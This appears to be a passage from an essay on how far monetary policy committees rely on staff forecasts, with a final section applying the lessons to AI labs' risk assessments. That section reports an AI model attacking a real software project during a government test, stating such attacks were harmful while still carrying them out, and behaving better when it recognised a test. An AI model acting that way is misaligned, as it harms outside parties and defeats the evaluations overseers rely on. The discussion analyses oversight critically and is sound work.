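The formula explains over 98 percent of the variation in the interest rate. That figure is a poor measure of the staff's influence, because the formula also includes the rate set at the previous meeting, and rates usually change only a little from one meeting to the next.

Members set lower rates than the formula implied when economic uncertainty was high. In estimates for the period before 2009, members who had worked in finance voted for rates about 0.06 points higher than former academics did. Rates were about 0.4 points higher relative to the formula under a Democratic president, but those years included only one Democratic president and one Republican, so the gap could reflect other changes between the 1990s and the 2000s. It fell to less than 0.1 points when the study included the years up to 2011.

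Differences between members' forecasts and the staff's did not clearly explain the departures. A member who forecast inflation one point higher than the staff voted for a rate only 0.03 points higher relative to the formula, with a standard error of 0.03. The Romers' much larger estimate, 0.31, comes from a different test, which compared the whole committee's forecast with its decision. Bennani and colleagues used individual votes, and most members vote with the majority even when their forecasts differ. A member's forecast could therefore have influenced the discussion without making that member's vote differ from the others'.

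### The recession forecast of March 2023

Two American banks, Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank, failed less than two weeks before the committee met in March 2023. According to the Federal Reserve's minutes, the staff expected the effects to include a mild recession starting later that year, followed by a recovery over the next two years. The committee still voted unanimously to raise rates by a quarter of a percentage point, to between 4¾ and 5 percent.

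Committee members had seen stronger data since December, which offset some of their concern about the banks. This helps explain why they seemed to overrule their staff. Their median forecast for growth in 2023 was 0.4 percent, only slightly below the 0.5 percent they had forecast in December (investingLive, 2023). Their median forecast for unemployment at the end of the year fell from 4.6 to 4.5 percent.

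Members were closer to the staff than these small revisions suggest. If the economy was growing at an annual rate of about 2 percent in the first quarter, the median forecast of 0.4 percent for the whole year implied roughly no growth over the other three quarters. The median also implied that unemployment, which was 3.6 percent in February, would rise by almost a full percentage point by the end of the year. The minutes do not give the staff's growth figure, so outsiders cannot yet tell how far apart the two forecasts were.

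The staff's warning may still have influenced the decision. Several participants considered leaving rates unchanged, and some said they would have considered a half-point increase if the banks had not failed. Members could also have accepted the recession forecast and still raised rates. The staff expected inflation of 2.8 percent that year, well above the target, and members thought a period of slow growth was needed to reduce it.

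The recession did not come. HSBC's *A hawkish pause* shows that by June members had raised their median growth forecast for 2023 to 1.0 percent and lowered their unemployment forecast to 4.1 percent. The staff did not drop their recession forecast until July, when spending and activity had been stronger than they expected, according to the minutes quoted in Calculated Risk's *FOMC Minutes* (2023). At the July meeting the committee raised rates again, to between 5¼ and 5½ percent.

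By December, the members' median forecast for growth in 2023 was 2.6 percent, according to the Federal Reserve's projections, and the first official estimate was 3.1 percent. The members had been closer than the staff on growth, though their March forecast was more than 2 points too low. Inflation was about 2.8 percent, as the staff had forecast, while the members' median forecast was 3.3 percent. A committee that dismissed the whole staff forecast because of its recession warning would also have dismissed the more accurate inflation forecast.

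### Why a close match does not prove dependence

Members and staff look at much the same data, so their views would often agree even if neither influenced the other. Franses and colleagues found a correlation of 0.97 between the staff's growth forecasts and the members'. With that correlation, if a committee set rates entirely according to its own growth forecast and never read the staff's, the staff's forecast would still explain about 94 percent (0.97 squared) of the variation in rates.

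The staff also try to anticipate the committee's decisions. Before the November 1994 meeting, they assumed that rates would rise by 1.5 percentage points over the following six months. When the staff build an expected increase into their forecast and the committee then raises rates, the forecast will help to predict the decision even if no member was persuaded by it. The staff may also write more about subjects they know worry members, which would make the text scores predict decisions as well. A chair who pressed the staff to change their forecast could also make it a better predictor of the decision.

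A poor match between decisions and the forecast would not prove independence either, because members might accept every number in the forecast but respond differently from usual if they care more about inflation than before. In November 1994 the staff's analysis supported an increase of 0.5 points, but Greenspan persuaded the committee to raise rates by 0.75 points, arguing that "a mild surprise would be of significant value" in showing that the committee was serious about inflation. Of that increase, 0.21 points counts as a shock in Aruoba and Drechsel's equation, but Greenspan could make this argument without rejecting the staff's forecast.

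### Influence through the policy options

The staff can also influence a decision through the options they prepare, as in the earlier example where a member voted to hold rates only because the staff had not offered a smaller increase.

The usual tests are not designed to detect the influence of the policy options that staff present. Aruoba and Drechsel left out the documents containing these options because they describe hypothetical outcomes, which could have distorted the text scores. If the staff always offered higher rates when they forecast higher inflation, the effect of the options would appear in the equation as a response to the forecast.

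In November 1994 the staff offered the committee two options, no change and an increase of half a point, and the committee raised rates by more than half a point. Such cases seem to be unusual. In recent decades the staff have generally prepared an easier option, a tighter one and one in between, and the committee has usually adopted something close to the middle. The staff may be steering members towards that option, or they may put in the middle what they expect the committee, and especially the chair, to want.

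To learn whether the staff's list of options influences members' choices, researchers could study meetings where the staff changed the range of options for a practical reason unrelated to the economy. The committee could also ask two groups of staff to draft options separately from the same forecast. If members usually chose the middle option on whichever list they received, the list would be influencing them.

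### How to tell persuasion from agreement

The most useful evidence would be a record of what members thought before they saw the staff's forecast. Each member could privately submit an inflation forecast and a preferred interest rate, read the Tealbook, and then submit both again. The weight the member gave the staff's inflation forecast would be:

weight = (second forecast − first forecast) / (staff forecast − first forecast)

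A member who first forecast 3.0 percent, read a staff forecast of 2.6 and then changed to 2.7 would have given the staff forecast a weight of 0.75. The change in the member's preferred interest rate would show whether the staff forecast also affected their view on policy.

New data might arrive between the two submissions, so the committee could give the Tealbook to half its members, chosen at random, a day before the rest. All members would submit their second forecast just before the other half received the Tealbook. Any average difference in how far the two groups moved towards the staff's forecast would then be due to reading it. Nineteen policymakers submitting at eight meetings a year would produce about 150 pairs of forecasts, although pairs from the same meeting would not be fully independent. The delay would do little harm, since the members who waited would still have several days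 to read the document.

Staff mistakes in older records can provide some evidence of how much a committee relied on the staff. If the staff misread a statistic or miscalculated, members working independently would be unlikely to make the same mistake, so a decision that moved in the direction of the error would suggest reliance on the staff. Disputed staff judgments are less useful, because members might have reached the same judgments on their own.

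Transcripts of Federal Reserve meetings can show that a member changed position during a meeting, but not that the staff's Tealbook had persuaded a member the week before. They are still the best source for particular episodes. On the usual schedule, the transcript and Tealbook from March 2023 will come out at the end of 2028. They should show how deep a recession the staff expected, what interest rates the staff assumed and which options the staff gave the committee.

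## What happens when staff and committee are wrong together

A committee can accept the staff's forecast, form its own or consult rival advisers, but each approach works only if somebody has a good forecast. Almost nobody did in early 2021, when the Board staff, FOMC members and private forecasters all expected American inflation to stay close to 2 percent. Inflation then rose to levels last seen in the early 1980s.

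### How the staff missed the surge

Outsiders have had to wait for the Tealbooks from 2021 and 2022, but three of the Board's own economists have already described what the staff forecast and why. Peneva, Rudd and Villar (2025) wrote *Retrospective on the Federal Reserve Board Staff's Inflation Forecast Errors since 2019* as background for the FOMC's 2025 review of its strategy, and they were frank about their own division's failures.

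The table shows the staff's forecasts of core inflation, which leaves out food and energy prices. Each figure is the percentage rise over the year to the fourth quarter.

| Tealbook | Core inflation in 2021 | Core inflation in 2022 | The staff's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | 2.2 | About 2 | Reopening would cause limited, temporary shortages |
| July 2021 | 3.1 | | Car prices and travel explained most of the jump |
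| October 2021 | 4.0 | | Shortages were worse than expected but would stop adding to inflation by mid-2022 |
| January 2022 | 4.6 (estimated outcome) | 2.8 | Shortages would ease more slowly, and the labour market was very tight |
| March 2022 | | 3.8 | Inflation had come in high again, and rents were rising fast |

The government first reported 2022 core inflation as 4.7 percent, so even the March 2022 forecast was almost a percentage point too low.

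In March 2021 the staff forecast economic growth of 6.5 percent that year, slightly more than the economy achieved, and expected unemployment to fall to 2.7 percent in 2023. They expected this exceptionally strong economy to produce only modest inflation, because inflation had hardly responded to unemployment for 25 years.

Their later forecasts were also reasonable given the data they had. Between March and June 2021, vehicles and travel accounted for more than 70 percent of the acceleration in core prices. A shortage of computer chips was limiting car production, and travel prices were recovering from the pandemic, so both increases looked temporary. Monthly inflation then fell from about 0.55 percent in the spring to 0.25 percent in the summer, and in October the staff thought the worst was over. In the last three months of the year it rose again, to about 0.45 percent, and spread to more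 products, and in a December briefing the staff described it as "high, broad, and stubborn".

But the staff kept revising their inflation forecasts upward. A forecaster who makes full use of new information should revise down about as often as up. A few upward revisions in a row could be bad luck, but each time the staff had assumed that the causes of high inflation would fade over the following year. A committee could have noticed that pattern by late 2021 without a better forecast of its own.

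### The equation behind the forecast

The staff's forecast was judgmental, but for inflation more than a few months ahead they relied heavily on a Phillips curve, an equation that relates inflation to unemployment. In words, theirs was:

inflation = α × (previous inflation) + (1 − α) × (underlying inflation) + β × (unemployment − natural rate) + supply shocks + temporary surprises

The equation includes previous inflation because firms do not adjust all their prices at once. The closer α is to 1, the longer a burst of inflation lasts. Underlying inflation is the rate that would eventually prevail if nothing disturbed the economy. The staff thought it depended on people's long-run expectations and held it constant at about 1¾ percent. The natural rate is the level of unemployment that puts no pressure on inflation. β is negative, so unemployment below the natural rate raises inflation. Supply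 shocks are changes in import and energy prices relative to other prices, and the last term covers unusual factors such as a change in what the government pays doctors.

An example with invented values for α and β shows why the staff's forecasts were so low. Suppose α is 0.5 and β is −0.1. Inflation was 1.4 percent last year, underlying inflation is 1.75 percent, and unemployment is 2 points below its natural rate. With no shocks, the equation gives inflation of about 1.8 percent. For low unemployment alone to produce inflation of 4.6 percent, unemployment would have to be 30 points below its natural rate, which is impossible.

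Peneva and colleagues tested whether better forecasts of unemployment, import prices and energy prices would have prevented the staff's error. They estimated an equation like this on data from before the pandemic, then entered the actual values of all three. The equation still predicted only a small part of the surge in inflation. Most of the error therefore came from the equation, which left out important causes of inflation or gave them too little weight. Measuring the labour market by job vacancies per unemployed person, as many economists have since proposed, would have added only 0.15 percentage points to predicted inflation in 2021 and 0.45 in 2022.

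A committee member who accepted the staff's equation but correctly expected lower unemployment or higher oil prices would still have forecast far too little inflation. To do much better, the member would have had to reject a relationship that had worked since the mid-1990s. The staff knew this relationship might not last, since they did not fully understand why inflation had become so stable, but they had little recent evidence about what would replace it.

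### What the staff changed

By March 2021 the staff had allowed for inflation to respond more strongly when unemployment became very low. They kept the adjustment small because the evidence, mostly from comparisons of American cities, suggested a moderate effect.

They made larger changes from the end of 2021. In December they stopped treating underlying inflation as constant and let high actual inflation raise it, a change that added about half a point to the forecast at its peak. They also began to add an effect from wage growth that their wage models could not explain. In March 2022 they gave more weight to a model based on market rents, which feed into the official housing figures only slowly. Over the same period they came to assume that shortages would last longer, and that prices pushed up by a shortage would not necessarily fall back when it ended.

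The staff also changed how they put the forecast together. Before the pandemic, they had assumed that unusual price changes in particular industries would cancel out after a few months. They began to forecast goods, housing and other services separately and add up the results, so that a shortage of cars could affect the forecast for longer. These changes helped, but the staff's forecasts were still too low until late 2022, after inflation had peaked.

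### Whether anyone gave a usable warning

The Chicago Fed's *Forecasting Inflation During the Pandemic* (2025) compares the FOMC's median projections with those of professional forecasters and households. The table gives the average size of their errors in percentage points. Only forecasts of the same measure are comparable, because the core inflation forecasts are for the following calendar year and the consumer price forecasts are for the next 12 months.

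| Forecaster | Measure | Before the pandemic | From spring 2020 to the end of 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOMC median | Core inflation | 0.28 | 1.39 |
| Large bond dealers | Core inflation | 0.36 | 1.46 |
| Survey of Professional Forecasters | Core inflation | 0.34 | 1.54 |
| Blue Chip financial economists | Consumer prices | 0.70 | 2.57 |
| Households, University of Michigan | Consumer prices | 1.22 | 2.18 |
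| Households, New York Fed | Consumer prices | 1.83 | 2.55 |

Policymakers were slightly more accurate than professional forecasters, but they submitted their forecasts two to four weeks later. In late 2021 the Survey of Professional Forecasters predicted core inflation of 2.3 percent for 2022, the bond dealers 2.5 percent and the FOMC median 2.7 percent. The staff's forecast in January was 2.8 percent. All four forecasts were about 2 percentage points too low.

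Households in the Michigan survey did better than the professionals, and those in the New York survey did about equally well. Households had always tended to expect too much inflation, which could have made them right by accident when inflation rose. To check this, the Chicago Fed corrected each group's forecasts for that group's average error before the pandemic. Households still did better, with average errors of about 2.5 points compared with 3.0 for the Blue Chip economists.

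Households' inflation expectations also started rising early, when the pandemic began, while those of professional forecasters fell. But a committee in 2020 would have known that households had been much less accurate than forecasters for years, and survey responses don't include reasoning that members could examine. Households may also have been assuming that current inflation would continue, which worked in 2021 and 2022 but failed when inflation fell in 2023. Their expectations were a good reason to ask the staff for a more severe scenario but could not show how high inflation would go.

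Committee members offered little warning. In March 2021 their highest forecast for core inflation that year was about 2.5 percent, only 0.3 percentage points above the staff's. Nobody voted against the committee's decisions in 2021. James Bullard of the St. Louis Reserve Bank dissented in March 2022 because he wanted a larger rate increase, but by then inflation had been high for about a year.

The best-known warning came from an outsider, former Treasury secretary Lawrence Summers, who wrote in the Washington Post in February 2021 that the government's planned stimulus could cause inflationary pressure not seen in a generation. The staff also expected the stimulus to produce a boom, and disagreed with him only about how much inflation it would cause. To act on the warning, the committee would have had to believe that inflation would respond to low unemployment far more strongly than it had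 since the 1990s.

It is still unclear how far Summers was right about the cause. Hajdini, Shapiro and colleagues (2025), in *Inflation Since the Pandemic*, reviewed the research and found no consensus on how much strong demand mattered relative to disrupted supply. One study they cite estimated that government support had added 3 percentage points to inflation by the end of 2021, while another put the effect at 0.3. Most estimates suggest that the tight labour market explains only part of the surge.

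Summers was also less accurate about how the surge would end. In June 2022 he said that bringing inflation down would require several years of unemployment above 5 percent, or a shorter period at a much higher rate. In July the staff forecast that inflation would fall by 4.9 points by the end of 2024 while unemployment rose by only 0.8 points. Inflation actually fell by about 4.5 points and unemployment rose by 0.5. If the committee had replaced its staff after 2021 with Summers, their most successful critic, it would have received worse advice in 2022.

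The staff did warn the committee that inflation might exceed the staff forecast, and by July 2021 they judged that the risks were mainly on that side. In March they had also prepared a scenario with much stronger price pressures, in which people lost confidence that inflation would stay low. Even in that scenario, inflation including food and energy was only 2.4 percent at the end of 2022, while actual inflation was about 6 percent. With a 2 percent target and the squared loss used earlier, the loss is 0.16 at 2.4 percent inflation and 16 at 6 percent. Members who tested their policy against that scenario would have learned almost nothing about the danger they faced.

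This is a weakness in any plan to have members choose from scenarios the staff prepare. The staff started with their usual equation and made the pressures somewhat larger, so the result stayed close to the forecast. The committee could instead have named a bad outcome, such as inflation of 5 percent, and asked the staff what would produce it and which data would show it first. The staff could have answered without believing the outcome was likely.

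### Why a second opinion may add little

The earlier Dallas comparison also implies how closely the staff's errors matched those of private forecasters. Rewriting the formula for an average's error in terms of the two typical errors, s₁ and s₂, gives:

average's mean squared error = (s₁² + s₂² + 2ρs₁s₂) / 4

Here ρ (rho) is the correlation between the two sets of errors. It is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always rise and fall together. The Dallas figures of 1.63 for the staff, 1.58 for Blue Chip and 1.54 for their average then give:

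ρ = (4 × 1.54 − 1.63 − 1.58) / (2 × 1.60) = 0.92

This value is calculated from rounded figures, and Chudik and Martínez García did not publish it. Because of rounding alone, the true value could be anywhere from 0.91 to 0.93. The formula also assumes that each forecaster's errors average zero.

Averaging barely reduced the typical miss of about 1.3 points, but would have cut it to 0.9 if the errors had been unrelated. Adding more forecasters of the same kind would hardly help. If each had a mean squared error of 1.6 and every pair of errors had a correlation of 0.92, the average of n forecasts would have a mean squared error of 1.6 × (0.92 + 0.08/n). Even with thousands of forecasters, the typical miss would be about 1.21 points.

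An adviser whose errors were unrelated to the staff's could have a mean squared error of about 4.5, almost three times the staff's, and still help as much as Blue Chip did. Policymakers therefore have reason to consult people who use different data or theories, as some of Kevin Warsh's task forces might, even if those people are usually less accurate. Such people are hard to find because most forecasters study the same official statistics and learned the same economics.

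The correlation of 0.92 comes from four mostly calm decades, and the errors may be even more alike in a crisis. Ben Bernanke found a correlation of 0.97 in Britain over a period that included the recent surge. A large, unexpected shock pushes every forecast off in the same direction, so a second opinion may be less useful in a crisis, when the committee most needs one.

Forecasters who work separately can still make the same mistake. Stephen Axilrod, who was on the Board staff from 1952 to 1986, described an early case in the Federal Reserve Board's *Interview with Stephen H. Axilrod* (2008). In 1968 Congress raised taxes, and government economists feared that this would slow the economy too much. The Board staff's own forecast, as Axilrod remembered it, was not very different. This agreement made the danger look more certain than it was. The Federal Reserve cut the rate at which it lends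 to banks, but the economy slowed less than forecast, and the Federal Reserve had to reverse the cut within about eight months.

### Misjudging the economy's capacity in the 1970s

American policymakers made a longer and more costly shared error in the 1970s, when they thought the economy could produce much more without raising inflation than it really could. Athanasios Orphanides, then an economist at the Board, studied what this did to interest rates. He used the Taylor rule, which in its original form is:

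interest rate = 2 + inflation + 0.5 × (inflation − 2) + 0.5 × output gap

Suppose inflation is 6 percent and the economy is producing what it can sustain, so the output gap is zero. The rule gives an interest rate of 10 percent. If policymakers wrongly believe output is 6 percent below capacity, the rule gives 7 percent. They would set rates 3 percentage points too low while following a sensible rule.

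In *Activist Stabilization Policy and Inflation* (2000), Orphanides applied the Taylor rule to the figures the Commerce Department had published at the time. The interest rates it gave for the 1970s were not very different from those the Federal Reserve set. In *The quest for prosperity without inflation* (2003), he compared estimates of the output gap made during those years with estimates based on the data available at the end of 1994. On this account, policymakers in the 1970s could have cared about inflation as much as their successors did and still have produced too much of it.

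Productivity, the amount each worker produces in an hour, had begun to grow more slowly. An economist who assumed the old trend would continue would see output fall short of it and conclude that workers and factories were idle, although the economy's capacity had grown less than expected. Joyce Zickler, who joined the Board staff in 1975, recalled in the Federal Reserve Board's *Interview with James L. Kichline* (2007) that "we didn't fully understand why productivity growth slumped". She and her colleagues argued about the trend and about the natural rate of unemployment, but they had to put a number in the forecast before each meeting.

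Some of the necessary analysis was missing. Jared Enzler, another staff economist, worked on a measure of how fully factories were using their capacity. In the Federal Reserve Board's *Oral History Interview Jared Enzler* (2013), he said he didn't think his colleagues had given much thought to how that measure and unemployment were connected to inflation. Axilrod thought that both the staff and the FOMC had paid too little attention to real interest rates, or interest rates minus inflation. When prices are rising by 8 percent a year, someone who borrows at a seemingly high rate of 6 percent repays less in real terms than they borrowed.

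Other economists doubt that honest error explains so much. Nikolsko-Rzhevskyy and Papell (2009), in *Taylor Rules and the Great Inflation*, measured the economy's capacity from research on the natural rate of unemployment published during the 1970s. If that research implied less spare capacity than the official figures did, policymakers could have avoided part of their mistake by reading more widely, and a rival adviser could have warned them.

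*Political Constraints on Monetary Policy During the Great Inflation* uses the FOMC's records to examine why the committee acted as it did at key turning points, and emphasises political pressure. Axilrod's recollections support this. He did not think better analysis would have made much difference, because he saw no willingness to accept the severe recession that reducing inflation would have required.

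These explanations are compatible. If members thought the economy had plenty of spare capacity, they would expect inflation to fall without a recession and see little reason to cause one. The staff's inflation forecasts were also too low on average in those years, which made waiting look less harmful than it was. But even members with accurate information might have waited, since Congress and the public would have blamed them for the unemployment a recession would bring.

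Axilrod said that the years from 1979 to 1982, when the Federal Reserve eventually brought inflation down, were the only time he could think of when the forecast had little importance. Paul Volcker's committee had one objective, reducing inflation, and it tried to control the money supply instead of responding to each new forecast. A committee that suspects it shares its staff's errors can similarly choose a policy that depends less on estimates it cannot trust. That approach has its own dangers, as the later trouble with controlling the money supply showed.

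### Arthur Burns and his staff

So far this account has assumed that the staff reported what they believed. The most obvious reason to question that is Arthur Burns, chairman from 1970 to 1978, an eminent economist with a fierce temper who was under political pressure himself. In *How Richard Nixon Pressured Arthur Burns*, Abrams (2006) used White House tapes to document how Nixon, who wanted easier policy before the 1972 election, tried to influence him. It is still disputed whether Burns eased because of the pressure or because he thought the economy needed it.

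Axilrod recalled that when Charles Partee, the Board's research director, resisted something Burns wanted to do, Burns replied that he had "lots of people in New York" who could do it. Burns could also be so harsh in briefings that Axilrod, as a section chief, kept economists he thought Burns might hurt out of them. This may have kept some unwelcome analysis from the Board.

Axilrod did not say that the dispute with Partee was about a forecast, and he thought Burns had improved the staff's work by refusing to accept weak arguments. James Kichline, who became research director in 1977, said the staff improved their forecasting methods in the 1970s mainly because the old ones frustrated them, not necessarily because of pressure from the chairman.

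The clearest account of Burns shaping the staff's analysis is about how they measured inflation. Stephen Roach, a staff economist at the time, recalled that after the oil price rise of 1973 Burns told them to remove energy from the consumer price index, because monetary policy had not caused the increase. He then had them remove food, and later other items whose prices were rising quickly, each time with a special explanation. Eventually only about 35 percent of the index was left, and even that was rising at a double-digit rate. Leaving out volatile prices can be useful, and core inflation measures do so today, but Burns seems to have chosen what to remove after seeing which prices had risen, so the staff's figures supported what he already believed.

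Burns also influenced his fellow committee members. Axilrod remembered that Burns spoke first at meetings, whereas the previous chairman, William McChesney Martin, had spoken last. Chappell, McGregor and Vermilyea found in *The persuasive power of a Committee Chairman* that members favoured interest rates closer to Burns's when he spoke early. Several members' opinions can therefore seem independent when they come from the chair.

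### Telling honest error from deference to the chair

One way to test for deference is to compare the staff with forecasters who had no reason to please the chairman. In 2021 private forecasters made almost the same mistake as the staff, which suggests that the mistake was mostly honest. The staff also forecast much better than private firms in the Romers' tests, and much of that evidence came from Burns's time. They would probably not have done so well if they had changed their forecasts substantially to suit him, though their greater skill could still hide a small slant.

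Timing is harder to interpret. On November 30, 2021, Jerome Powell, then the chairman, told Congress that it was probably time to stop calling inflation "transitory". In December the staff began to let high inflation raise their estimate of underlying inflation. They may have felt freer to change their forecast after Powell's statement. But they and Powell had just seen the unexpectedly high inflation figures for October, so they could easily have reached the same conclusion separately.

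The two problems also need different remedies. Job security and keeping drafts from the chair would protect staff who were afraid to disagree, but would have done little in 2021, when the staff seem to have believed their forecast. Different data and more severe scenarios would have helped then, but staff who wanted to please the chair could make those scenarios mild too. If staff adapt their forecast to the chair's views, a committee that accepts it is unknowingly deferring to the chair.

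The Board could make deference easier to detect by saving each forecast before the chair comments on it, along with a record of later changes and the reasons for them. Researchers could then test whether those changes favoured the chair's preferred policy and whether they made the forecast more accurate. Changes that repeatedly favoured the chair's policy and made the forecast worse would be evidence of pressure. A change after the chair's comments would not be enough by itself, because a chair who is a good economist will sometimes improve a forecast.

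## What carries over to an AI lab's assessment of its own risks

Suppose several governments jointly own a laboratory that builds the world's most capable AI models. The lab wants to train a new model, which takes weeks or months of computing, and the governments' representatives on its board must approve the training before it begins. Most of what they know about the danger comes from the lab's own risk assessment, a written judgment of what harm the model could do and whether the planned safeguards would prevent it.

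Like an interest-rate committee, the representatives would have the authority to decide, while their employees would have most of the knowledge. The gap in expertise would probably be wider than at the FOMC, where many members are economists. Romer and Romer remark that less expert committees have even less to add to a staff forecast, but this doesn't settle how far the representatives should defer to their employees. The Romers recommended deference only after comparing decades of staff forecasts with what happened, and no AI lab has a record like that.

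People who propose a joint lab often take CERN, the European physics laboratory, as their model, and it once faced a small version of this problem. Before CERN started its largest particle collider in 2008, some people feared that the collisions could create something that would destroy the Earth. A group of physicists, most of them CERN employees, assessed the danger, and outside scientists who advise CERN's governing council reviewed their work. The physicists could point to similar collisions that cosmic rays had been causing throughout the universe for billions of years, but a new AI model has no such history. The evidence on how AI labs assess risk comes from private companies, and most of the detail comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and publishes long risk reports.

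### How often a prediction meets an outcome

The Federal Reserve's staff forecast inflation about eight times a year, and they learn how accurate each forecast was a year or so later. But a lab that judges a model unlikely to help anyone cause a catastrophe may never find out whether it was right. If no catastrophe happens, the judgment may have been correct, or it may have been wrong and the lab was lucky.

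Anthropic's assessment of biological risk shows how hard such judgments are to check. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 defines the two thresholds the company uses. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it could take the place of the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. In November 2026 Anthropic released a more capable model, Claude Mythos 5.2, and judged that it had not crossed CB-2.

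Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, quotes some of the evidence. Teams of specialists worked on research problems with the model's help, and graders scored their reports. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how new its ideas were. But the graders thought reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with an earlier model.

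Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed that the model had probably not crossed the threshold, but asked what number would have counted as crossing it. He also doubted that the method would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened. Unless someone specifies what would count as crossing the threshold, a verdict of "not yet" can't be checked the way an inflation forecast of 2.8 percent can be checked against actual inflation. His second objection resembles what Bernanke called incrementalism at the Bank of England, since every step can look small when assessors judge each model by how much it differs from the previous one.

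Some parts of a risk assessment can be checked against what happens, though. When the representatives vote on a training run, the model doesn't exist yet, so the lab has to predict what it will be able to do. A few months later, anyone with access can test it. Anthropic already makes such predictions. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage saying that METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, was able to see the company's forecasts of how a future model would perform.

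Predictions about safeguards can also fail visibly. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes how Anthropic revised an earlier rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons after discovering an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the software that screens what people ask a model to do. In the same report, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment, meaning models that act against their developers' intentions, from "very low" to "low". It cited recent disclosures about how models behaved in cybersecurity tests. These are real corrections, but nobody can measure their size because Anthropic never attached a probability to "very low" or "low".

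Tests can mislead in a way that economic statistics do not. In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, an Anthropic model attacked a real software project outside the test. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no harm resulted. When the institute's researchers replayed the situation, telling the model that the target was real did not make it attack less often. When they asked it separately, it often said that such an attack would be harmful. Anthropic's account, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

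A model's statements about what it should do are therefore weak evidence of what it will do. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested. If a model behaves well because it has recognised a test, its good behaviour predicts little about ordinary use. Central bank forecasters don't have this problem with inflation, which doesn't fall when statisticians collect prices.

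### Whether outsiders can make a rival estimate

Private firms could compete with the Federal Reserve's staff because most of the necessary data was public. Outsiders who want to estimate the risks of an unreleased AI model have much less information. A recent dispute over how fast Anthropic was improving its models gives some idea of how much this difference matters.

The dispute is about a danger that AI companies take seriously. If AI speeds up the work of building better AI, models could gain dangerous abilities faster than people can develop safeguards. Between August and October 2026, a METR team spent 11 weeks at Anthropic trying to measure this speedup. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), the team reviewed performance data on released and unreleased models, figures on computing and staffing, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 people.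 They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace.

That estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the test scores, and it falls to 1.4 if models from other labs are included. Still, it was higher than well-informed outsiders had expected. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not foreseen a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. He adds that someone who looked only at released models could argue that the pace had hardly changed apart from a single jump.

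METR's earlier work supports the same conclusion. In September, Anthropic reported that METR's testing of Mythos 5.1 was consistent with its own view that the model's effect on the pace of research was in line with existing trends. METR estimated a doubling only after it had seen the internal data. Testing one model is different from measuring a whole company's progress, but a lab's board that had only the test results would have known much less.

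METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers. That is a legitimate reason, and a joint lab would share it and perhaps have military secrets to protect as well. But the redactions prevent a second team from checking the first team's work. The Federal Reserve also keeps its forecasts secret, but it eventually releases them in full.

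Anthropic had also been more candid in private. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the company's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic described the speedup from AI as significant but less than a factor of 2. In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that a factor above 2 was plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

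The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, gave the lack of a sustained doubling caused by AI as one reason for its assessment of the model. The evidence could support either answer on whether AI has caused a doubling. METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. If the overall pace is 2.0 times the old one, AI alone would make it about 1.8 times, which is less than a doubling. If the pace is 2.9 times, at the top of METR's range, AI alone would make it about 2.5 times.

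People with inside information disagreed about whether Anthropic's July models had crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from these models was low, but said they might already have crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought they had. All sides largely agreed on the facts. A board told only that the models were "below the threshold" would not have known how close the call was, and would have needed the estimate and its range to make up its own mind.

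### What the assessors gain from a reassuring answer

Federal Reserve staff don't earn more when they forecast low inflation, though they may have views about policy, and in Arthur Burns's time some of them had reason to fear the chairman. At an AI company, many employees own shares, and a worrying assessment can delay a product. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was leading the race it wanted to slow down and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, accepts part of this argument. In September, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom that makes AI's risks more acute.

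Such incentives can have an effect even if nobody lies. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because its tests had become too easy for the model. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examines how the company ran that survey.

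The survey's key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The most reassuring answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent, so an employee who thought the chance was 40 percent and one who thought it was 0.1 percent would both have chosen it. The introduction also told employees that Anthropic would use the survey to rule a higher risk level in or out, and one heading referred to abilities "we don't expect to see".

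Five of the 16 employees at first gave a less reassuring answer. Anthropic asked those five to clarify their answers, then reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold. One of the five had never directly said that it didn't. In its original review, METR (2026) objected that the company had counted a missing answer as a no.

Some of the five may well have misread the question, but the company checked only one kind of answer. If four employees misread a question, two might give answers that are too alarming and two might give answers that are too reassuring. A company that follows up only the alarming answers corrects two of the mistakes and keeps the other two, so the result looks safer than it should. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the follow-ups, though it received only summaries of them. It agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on other evidence, including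 its own tests and months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research.

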